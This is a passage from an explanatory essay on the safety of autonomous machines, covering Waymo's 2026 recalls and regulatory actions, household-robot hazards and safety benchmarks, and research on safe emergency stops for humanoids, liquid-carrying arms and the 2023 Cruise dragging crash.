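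The NTSB's preliminary account of one case, on 12 January 2026, describes a different failure. An empty Waymo car met a school bus coming the other way on an Austin street and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

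Waymo's November fix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and stayed stopped until a person gave it wrong information. What looks like a single problem has therefore had three explanations: signals the car could not see, a conflict between two aims, and a person's wrong answer. What the drivers of the other five vehicles did makes Waymo's comparison with humans more believable, but it does not make a child crossing the road any safer.

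In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents happened after the company said it had finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports," as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

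Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of progress, but schools close for much of the summer, and illegal passes lead to citations only when a camera or an officer records them.

### Water, cones and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car only slowed down before driving in. Waymo reported no injuries. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the defect was that cars on faster roads might slow but not stop for such water.

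The same day, Waymo narrowed the domain by using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was quick because nobody had to teach the software to judge the depth of water. The remedy was interim, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe the final one in an amended report. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

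Freeway roadworks have been harder to fix. The table uses Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. The later figures come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), in which the car news site AutoSpies summarizes the November filings.

| Period in 2026 | What the cars did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of closures |
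| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeways again, began a software update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes | California banned driverless freeway operation, and Waymo stopped it nationwide |

Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it, or both. The second reason resembles the school-bus conflict, where a sensible aim also outranked a more important one. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help.

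On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. The DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways on 11 November, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo emphasised that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

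Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles by AutoSpies' count. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned manual traffic control and followed a crash on 8 May. AutoSpies reports that an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

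A person would normally assume that the officer's order still applied. In the factory cell, a stop likewise holds until somebody presses the reset button. A street has no reset button, and a car that waited for one would stay at the junction after the officer had left. The software therefore has to determine when an order ends, and in this case it apparently treated the order as over when it could not detect the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

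### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby.

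In its statement on the collision, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and argued that an attentive human driver would have done worse. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph cuts the energy of an impact by about seven-eighths.

NHTSA is looking at an earlier decision, namely how fast the car should have been going. The calculation resembles the one for placing a light curtain, except that the car has to keep the necessary distance clear in front of it as it moves. With speed v, reaction time T and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

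d = v · T + v² / 2a

Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and 3.7 metres from 10 mph. If a child ran out five metres ahead, the car would stop in time at 10 mph but not at 17 mph. Good braking therefore does not answer the regulator's question, though these figures are illustrative and do not show that 17 mph was too fast on that street.

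The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave there, whether they keep to the speed limit, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation was still open in November 2026, and none of the five recalls described above changed the software in response to the collision.

### Fixing one case at a time

A Waymo spokesperson called the November recall filings "standard steps" in refining the technology as it expands to more complex driving, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Improving the system through recalls has an advantage over training human drivers, since one incident can lead to a correction in every car within weeks. Whether these corrections will eventually leave few dangerous situations depends on how the remaining ones are distributed.

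Two imaginary streets show why. On one, 100 kinds of situation confuse the car, and each occurs once in a million miles. On the other, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in a billion miles. On either street, a new car gets into trouble about once every 10,000 miles. Suppose the fleet drives 100 million miles, as Waymo's had by July 2025, and engineers perfectly fix every kind of situation that confuses it along the way. On the first street, they will almost certainly have fixed all 100 kinds. On the second, the fleet will have met only about 10% of the kinds, so the car will still get into trouble about 90% as often as before.

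Real streets presumably have both common and rare kinds of situations, and real fixes are imperfect. Waymo's record gives some support to each side. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that earlier recalls dealt with towed vehicles and poles. Neither problem appears in the 2026 recalls, so those fixes may have held. The crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo also reports far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have.

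With roadworks, however, engineers can correct the cases they have seen without covering the rest. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in May 2024 that included cars entering construction zones, and it closed the case in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls, as Asianet Newsable (2025) reported. Cars entered construction zones again the following April and May, and in the autumn after the June update. Construction zones are a single category in a recall report, but they include closed ramps, gaps between cones and lanes that change overnight.

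The crash rate can fall even as these failures recur. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they do not appear in crash statistics. A car may drive at speed among road workers many times before it hits one. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. A fleet that drives two million miles a week meets a once-in-ten-million-miles situation about every five weeks, and a fleet that drives twice as far meets it twice as often.

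The company is also adding roads and changing its software while it fixes known problems. Freeways exposed the cars to new situations, and the August 2025 software caused trouble again with a situation they had apparently handled before. Case-by-case fixes are probably reducing the common dangers, but the public record does not show that they are reducing the rare ones faster than new roads and software add to them.

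Before it lifts the ban, the California DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations", CBS News reports. Waymo can build tests for the first two, but the department has not published a list of the other situations, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a complete one.

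## Home robots and hazards the instruction leaves out

A driverless car has one kind of task, and traffic law sets out much of what it must not do. A household robot could have a different task every few minutes, and there is no equivalent of traffic law indoors. If its owner says "clean the kitchen", the robot has to work out which movements to make and what must not happen while it makes them. The arm with the castings doesn't have to do either, because its program specifies every movement and an engineer has checked them all.

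Owners leave most safety requirements out of their instructions because another adult would take them for granted. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it to keep the two apart but probably won't say so.

Hazards in a household can develop while a robot carries out a harmless order, as things in the room change. Teaching the robot to refuse dangerous orders doesn't solve this, because it has to remove the danger and still finish the job. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that early safety tests for such robots mostly checked whether the software aborted hazardous instructions.

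### From the instruction to the motors

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind, where she heads robotics. A planning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 receives the owner's request, monitors the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. It sends each step to a vision-language-action model, which produces the motor commands. In one demonstration, a humanoid was asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin.

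Suppose the robot is cleaning the kitchen instead and has to keep bleach away from ammonia. That requirement can get lost at any stage.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most vision-language-action models receive an observation and a task instruction, with no separate input for what must stay protected. A developer can write "never mix cleaning products" ahead of the owner's request, but nothing guarantees that the model will prioritize the warning over the request.

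The model also has to match words to objects in the camera image. *VoLo* (2026), which describes a robot system that uses an action model as one tool among several, notes that such models "can struggle with open-vocabulary grounding", meaning they may not find the right object when people describe it in their own words. And if the labels on two white bottles face the wall, the image doesn't show which one contains bleach.

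The planner may then drop the caution when it divides up the job. "Spray the worktop" is a reasonable step, but it gives the action model no information about what is already on the worktop. The planner also has to judge when a step is finished. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model assigned video frames to the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, more often than competing models. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would pour about 48 millilitres too much.

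A robot can make a good plan and still move in the wrong way. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes it. They also warn that a robot can produce a sensible plan and then act against it, so an engineer who reads only the plan may miss the problem.

Finally, the room may change before the motors respond. Tsai and colleagues stress that the relevant delay runs from a change in the room to a change in the robot's motion, including any movements the robot has already committed to. Google's newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs on cloud servers, which adds to the delay, according to *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, UA.News' summary of an Ars Technica report.

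These errors can all happen without a broken part, and a safety check at one stage does not rule them out. Tsai and colleagues point out that passing a check shows only that an action met a particular version of the requirement, on particular evidence, at a particular time.

### Physical safety and semantic hazards

Sinha and colleagues call dangers that depend on the robot's situation "contextual hazards", and they distinguish physical safety from semantic safety. They deal separately with cases where a robot's behaviour goes against people's values even though nobody meant any harm.

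Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states. An engineer might, for example, limit the gripper to 250 millimetres a second when it is within half a metre of a person's face. The force limits for factory robots that share a space with workers are another example. Once the unsafe set is defined, control theory offers several ways to stay out of it, which have worked on cars, drones and spacecraft.

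Semantic safety concerns common-sense limits that depend on what things are and what people use them for. A robot can hand a whole blueberry to an adult or a one-year-old with the same path, speed and force, but the one-year-old may choke. Sinha and colleagues also mention serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. In the heater example, the harm can come much later. The robot may be in another room when the blanket catches fire, and a device that checked only the robot's movements would have detected nothing wrong.

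Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such hazards. Part of the reason is the number of combinations. A home with 200 movable objects has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Most combinations are harmless most of the time, and a person could quickly dismiss whole categories. But a safe pair can become dangerous when somebody switches on a heater or a visitor brings a baby. Households also keep buying new things, so even a complete list would go out of date.

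Instead of listing hazards, a designer could give the robot one general rule, such as "do nothing that could injure anyone". This rule covers every kind of injury, but the robot still has to work out what could injure someone in a particular kitchen at that moment. The designer therefore has to worry about mistakes in the robot's judgement rather than gaps in the list.

The two kinds of safety overlap, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Making a robot light, slow and weak is a physical measure that also limits the damage from many semantic mistakes. It doesn't help with all of them, because handing over a blueberry or turning on a gas tap takes very little force.

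### A lamp, a pitcher and a cleaning cloth

Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before, and its software finds a path that keeps the arm away from the pitcher. When the robot lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table.

The software correctly checked the distance between the arm and the pitcher, but its model left out the cord linking the lamp to the pitcher. With the cord included, an ordinary physical model might have predicted the fall, so this hazard is closer to the physical end of the range than the blueberry is. The hard part is recognizing that the cord, among everything on the table, matters.

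If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle or ask the owner. They propose testing this with pairs of trials that use the same request, lamp and pitcher and differ only in the route of the cord. A robot that behaves identically in both trials has either missed the cord or ignored it. A robot that leaves the lamp where it is would count as having failed the task but protected the pitcher.

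In another of their examples, a robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse the cloth, but is interrupted before it finishes. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is now folded, and its appearance does not show whether there is still paint on it. Even with a perfect view of the room, the robot can get this right only if it knows what happened earlier. Paint on a chair is a nuisance, but if the cloth had wiped up raw chicken juices, the same mistake could make someone ill.

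A longer memory solves only part of the problem. Tsai and colleagues note that a memory system built to help with tasks may delete a fact once it is no longer useful for the current task. A record that the robot started rinsing the cloth, or even one marked "cleaned", does not prove that the paint came out. They propose keeping a restriction on the cloth until the robot has verified that this particular cloth is clean or an authorized person lifts the restriction.

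Researchers have built parts of such a system. According to Tsai and colleagues, a program called SafeManip includes a rule against touching a clean surface with a contaminated tool, but it gets its information about contamination from a simulator, and that information isn't available in a real kitchen. Another system, SafeMem, keeps a record of objects and their relationships after they leave the camera's view, and its developers have tried it on a physical robot arm.

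### What broad training supplies

Developers argue that a robot can learn most of this without a list. Parada writes that most robots are pre-programmed or remotely steered for narrow, repetitive tasks and cannot adapt to unpredictable environments. But a broadly trained model's data probably included many warnings about bleach, allergies and small children, so the model might apply them in a kitchen that no programmer has seen.

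Google's ASIMOV benchmarks test part of this claim. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original, created from real scenes and hospital injury reports, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0, a much smaller set for which people supplied the correct answers.

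In one of its cases, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury from four options, rate its severity, and judge whether a given action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk. Other parts of the benchmark use generated videos of accidents about to happen, and images in which the model must point to objects that a robot with certain limits could handle. The table gives the results for models available in September 2025.

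| What the model had to do | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | 287 videos | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
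| Point only to objects within the robot's stated limits | 164 images | Limits violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The 92.3% result supports the developers. A model that has never been in the grandmother's house can identify the pill as a poisoning risk without a rule written for that situation. The results were worse when the questions were closer to what a robot has to do. The models were weaker at judging actions than at naming dangers, and weaker with video than with text. They were worst at applying a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20 kg" to the things in a picture.

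The text score may also overstate the models' ability. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which their human raters disagreed, which probably left the clearer ones. The question "which of these injuries is most likely?" also implies that there is a danger to find, a hint that a robot told only to "clean the kitchen" doesn't get.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In July 2026, Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model enforces safety limits, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. These abilities are closer to what the lamp requires, but Parada's announcement includes no scores for them. The newest set, ASIMOV-Jailbreak from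 November 2026, covers deliberate attempts to make a robot do something dangerous.

Jindal and colleagues also found that all the models, including small ones, did better when they could reason for longer before answering. But the robot may be moving while the model reasons, and the smaller, faster models that suit a robot's own computer generally scored lower. Developers therefore have to choose between speed and accuracy.

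Training data may be part of the problem. Sinha and colleagues observe that researchers mostly collect and release demonstrations by experts in which everything goes well. A robot that learns from these may never have encountered a pitcher falling off a table. Staging accidents to record them could endanger people, so developers turn to text, human videos and simulation for examples. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google used another of its models to create thousands of simulations from real camera data, according to UA.News.

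### Thirty trials with a four-legged robot

Benchmarks made of text and pictures leave out movement. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) tested a system called CORE on a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot.

CORE starts with a general instruction to behave safely, but no map or list of hazards. A vision-language model identifies dangerous areas from the camera image, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. A second program finds the sign in the image and marks the area on a map of the floor. A safety filter then changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep the robot out of that area.

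The researchers tested the robot in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In three of the six tasks, the robot's ordinary controller steered it towards somewhere it should not go, and in the other three the route was acceptable. The robot did each task five times. CORE succeeded in 26 of the 30 runs, 13 dangerous and 13 acceptable. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed all 15 acceptable runs but prevented none of the 15 dangerous ones.

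All four of CORE's failures came from interpreting the scene. In one, the vision-language model was too cautious and blocked an acceptable route. In the other three, the system put the boundary in the wrong place or misidentified an object. The filter, which relies on established control theory, never failed to enforce a correct boundary.

Fifteen dangerous runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Two failures among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, even if the runs were independent, and five repeats of the same task probably aren't independent.

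Ravichandran and colleagues also ran 60 simulated trials, half of them dangerous, in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. CORE prevented 28 of the 30 dangerous outcomes. When a language model wrote the safety rules beforehand, without seeing the place, the system prevented only five because the rules were too generic. With the correct rules for each scene, it prevented 29. This is good evidence for broad training, since the model came close to matching rules written with full knowledge of the scene. The poor result with rules written beforehand also supports the view that nobody can write adequate rules without seeing the place.

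In some of the simulated failures, the vision-language model identified the hazard only after the robot had acted. In a separate test on 100 images, the model the researchers chose took 4.1 seconds on average and correctly identified 85% of the dangerous areas. A robot moving at a walking pace of one metre a second would cover about four metres in that time, more than the length of many kitchens.

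CORE would not have saved the pitcher either. It describes danger as areas the robot should not enter, using relations such as "near", "around" and "between". None of these relations can express that moving one object will pull another.

### The robots on offer and the standard for them

Common home robots, such as vacuum cleaners, do one job and carry nothing hot, sharp or heavy. Robots that accept open-ended instructions are at a much earlier stage. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described them as "still far from ready for the home". According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, Google was not about to offer robots to consumers and had trained its model specifically for every task in its promotional video. Google says the robots in the video worked autonomously, whereas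 remote operators controlled Tesla's robots in a well-known demonstration.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the successor in November as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety for real-world environments. So far, only Google's partners have access to it. UA.News reports that Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, and that its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's. A 100% increase could be from 45% to 90% or from 5% to 10%, so it is a poor measure of how often the robot succeeds.

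At several Mercedes-Benz plants in Europe, humanoids running the model put together sets of car parts with a 96% success rate. A household robot that did 50 jobs a day at that rate would fail at two of them. It would probably do worse, because its work would be less repetitive and involve unfamiliar objects. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining 4% would be difficult even for repetitive work. Parada said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks. A home robot needs the broad range, so it may have to be less accurate.

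Success rates are also a poor guide to safety. A robot that moves the lamp as its owner asked but breaks the pitcher has completed its task, while one that drops a sock has failed without doing any harm. According to *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, an article on the Belarusian technology site kv.by, Google reports that the share of tasks the robot completed safely near people rose by 43%. If that is a relative increase from 50%, the new share would be about 72%. Without the starting share, nobody can tell whether the result is good enough for a home.

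ISO 10218 excludes household robots, but ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots. The 2014 edition deals with mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. According to Tsai and colleagues, it covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, when a robot is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The broken pitcher could therefore fall within the standard's scope.

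The words "reasonably foreseeable" are hard to apply to a robot that accepts any request in ordinary language, because its intended use is whatever the owner asks it to do. The maker of a vacuum cleaner can list the ways people will use it, including letting a cat ride on top. The robot's maker can't list every use, but can still assess hazards that are much the same in every job, such as a fall, a trapped finger or an overheated battery.

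Stopping when someone comes close is one of these general protections. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory light curtain, by contrast, must have a performance level before anyone may rely on it.

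A maker could also narrow the intended use, as Waymo does with its operational design domain, and sell a robot that tidies and carries but does not cook or handle medicines or chemicals. That would remove many hazards, but the robot would still have to recognise when an ordinary request falls outside its intended use. For example, if someone asks it to wipe up a puddle on the bathroom floor, it has to find out whether the puddle is water or bleach.

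## When stopping is not safe

Every safeguard on the arm that stacks castings works by stopping the arm. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to whether and when power is cut.

| Stop category | Power | The arm with the castings | A two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | The brakes clamp the arm | It falls |
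| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The motors slow the arm, then the brakes hold it | It stops walking, then falls unless it has sat or lain down first |
| 2 | Stays on throughout | The motors hold the arm still | It stands for as long as its balancing software works |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off. The rule is based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. Ding and colleagues call such a machine fail-passive. Its great advantage is that it needs no sensors, software or electricity to stay safe, so a braked arm will still be safe after a week-long power cut.

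Outside the factory, stopping a robot can be unsafe because the robot may fall, its load may be dangerous, or it may have stopped in a dangerous place.

### A light curtain for a walking robot

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues published a study of how much of the factory method still works for a humanoid. They used a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up a one-inch cube and putting it down. The conveyor closed off most of the area, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

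The researchers built the detection and evaluation parts of the stop from certified components, so any part they could not certify had to be in the robot's reaction. The safety controller sends a stop message by radio to a program on the robot's own computer, which tells the walking software to come to a balanced stand. There are no contactors to cut the motors' power, so the robot stays powered, and an operator has to reset the system before it may move again.

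| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| The safety controller responds | 15–40 |
| The radio message travels | 30–39 |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| The robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, and the robot's own stop accounts for nearly 90% of that. With the formula used for the arm, a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s and the same 30-millimetre curtain, the minimum distance is:

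S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 mm

That is about three times the 608 mm that the arm needed, and more than the shorter side of the work area. It is also only enough if the robot stays in place. A robot walking towards the curtain at 500 mm/s, for example, could cover up to 550 mm before it stopped, which would increase the required distance to 2,438 mm. Ding and colleagues limit this extra distance by restricting where and how fast the robot may walk.

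The 1.1-second total also depends on the radio message arriving normally. If the message is lost, the robot stops only when a watchdog timer detects the missing signal, which can take up to 192 milliseconds. Using that delay instead of the usual radio delay, the total is about 1.27 seconds and the distance, not counting the robot's own approach, is about 2,165 mm.

Ding and colleagues tested a lost connection by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the mechanism works, but 12 successes cannot show that falls are rare. Even if the trials were independent, the result would be consistent with a robot that fell in up to about 22% of such stops. The researchers also planned 20 to 30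 trials each for situations such as someone breaking the light curtain while the robot walks, but have not yet published those results.

### Why the balancing software has no failure rate

The humanoid's balancing software does the job that contactors do in the robot cell, but nobody can calculate a rate of dangerous failures for it.

Part of the reason is practical. The software is Unitree's own, and Ding and colleagues have no established data on how it behaves when something goes wrong or how many of its faults it would detect. It also runs on an ordinary computer that isn't rated for safety work. Unitree could, in principle, fix both problems by opening up the software and switching to a safety-rated computer.

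A contactor's chance of opening barely depends on what the robot arm is doing, but a walking robot's chance of staying upright depends on when the stop command arrives. The robot can slow down quickly if both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to complete the step first. Braking too hard can topple it. An engineer could measure how often the robot stays up over thousands of stops, but the result would apply only to the mix of movements in the test, and a new task would change that mix.

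The balancing software also has to keep working after the robot stops. A worker who sees the robot standing still may walk up to it, and a sensor failure or software fault could then make it fall on the worker. Ding and colleagues recommend restricting the walking speed and treating a failure of the balancing software as a fall hazard that needs physical protection. That probably means keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall.

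The robot's stop has been tentatively compared to category 1, but it has not been established whether or when the power goes off. If the power never goes off, the stop looks more like category 2, which the rules do not accept for an emergency stop.

### Water in the gripper

A robot arm bolted to a table cannot fall over, but stopping it can still hurt someone if it is carrying hot liquid. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested emergency stops with a seven-jointed arm carrying water in a cylindrical container 80 millimetres across. They triggered the stop when the arm was moving at about half a metre per second.

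The method models the water as a pendulum that swings when the container speeds up or slows down. The controller repeatedly calculates the quickest stop that keeps the surface within a chosen angle, here 5 degrees, and can tilt the container to help. The comparison controller was designed to brake just as smoothly but did not account for the water.

| Stop | Time to stop | Greatest tilt of the water | Rise at the container's wall |
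|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the water | 0.73 s | 22.3° | 16.4 mm |
| Planned for the water | 0.87 s | 5.3° | 3.7 mm |

Planning for the water made the stop 0.14 seconds longer. If the arm had braked evenly in both stops, the extra time would have added only about three centimetres to its travel. That is usually worth it to avoid spilling hot tea, but not if a child's face is two centimetres away, so the robot needs information about what it might hit as well as what it is carrying. Hynninen and Kyrki's method treats all directions as equally hazardous, and they suggest that future versions should penalise some directions more than others.

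The controller also needs the right pendulum length, which depends on the container's width and how full it is. When the researchers deliberately made the pendulum 50% too long, the water tilted by 8.1 degrees. With one 50% too short, the arm took 0.99 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 1.8 degrees. A factory could measure its standard container once, but a household robot picks up mugs, jugs and saucepans. The researchers point out that the model may not fit even an ordinary coffee mug. The model also assumes that the liquid is level when the stop begins, so the robot must have been moving smoothly until then.

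Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot making the same delivery twice, once with an empty container and once with one full of water. When someone steps into its path, the usual stop works with the empty container but throws water at the person when the container is full. A gentler stop could prevent both the collision and the splash only if it started earlier. The robot therefore has to take the load into account before anything goes wrong, by moving more slowly or keeping further away from people. After stopping, it still has to put the container down somewhere safe, even if it abandons the delivery.

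### The car that pulled over

A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash. Developers therefore aim for a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car pulling over to the roadside. The roadside is often safer than the lane, but the car has to keep driving after something has gone wrong to get there.

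On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was driving through central San Francisco with nobody inside. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise commissioned to investigate, reconstructed what happened:

1. A car with a human driver, in the lane beside the robotaxi, hit a woman who was crossing against the light. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path.
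2. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped.
3. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The programmed response to such an impact was to pull over, whereas a correctly identified frontal collision would have kept the car where it was.
4. The car moved off towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), reaching more than 7 mph, before it stopped for good.

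The first stop was harmful only because of what came before it, and staying there would have been safe. The car moved again to reach what its software treated as a safer place.

To choose correctly, the car needed to detect that it had hit a person, locate her, and determine whether it could move without touching her. Exponent found that a camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. A human driver might not have seen her either, but Exponent concluded that an attentive one would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

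The rule for pulling over thus relied on the unstated assumption that whatever had hit the car was no longer touching it. That would be true after most minor scrapes. A designer can avoid relying on it by keeping the car still after any collision that might involve a person, until someone has checked. A stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind, and cars programmed to stop in any uncertain situation can obstruct many streets at once, as robotaxis did during a San Francisco power cut. But any movement would be so dangerous to a person under the car that waiting is usually better, even if the car probably hasn't hit anyone.

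California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would stay stopped in more situations after a collision. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few companies could expect to find such a rare case in road tests, but engineers could have looked for it by asking what might end up under the car after each kind of collision.

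Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging and had relied on a video that did not always play properly. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

If a humanoid can stop safely from some positions but not others, it would help to know whether it can stop safely from its current position before anyone presses the stop button. Sun and colleagues trained a monitor to estimate this continuously for a Unitree G1 as it picked up, carried and put down an object. The robot's stopping routine is designed to end in a stable stand, with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. If the monitor estimates that the chance of reaching that stand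 is too low, it can start the stop early, while stopping may still work.

Training a monitor by letting a real robot fall thousands of times would be expensive, so the researchers recorded the robot's states during real work and replayed them in a simulator. They started the stopping routine from each state to see whether it ended in a fall or collision, then concentrated on the states that the monitor misjudged. In their task, most failed stops happened without a fall, usually as the robot picked up or put down the object. The legs stayed in place but the arms or upper body hit something, so a humanoid can stop dangerously even when it keeps its balance.

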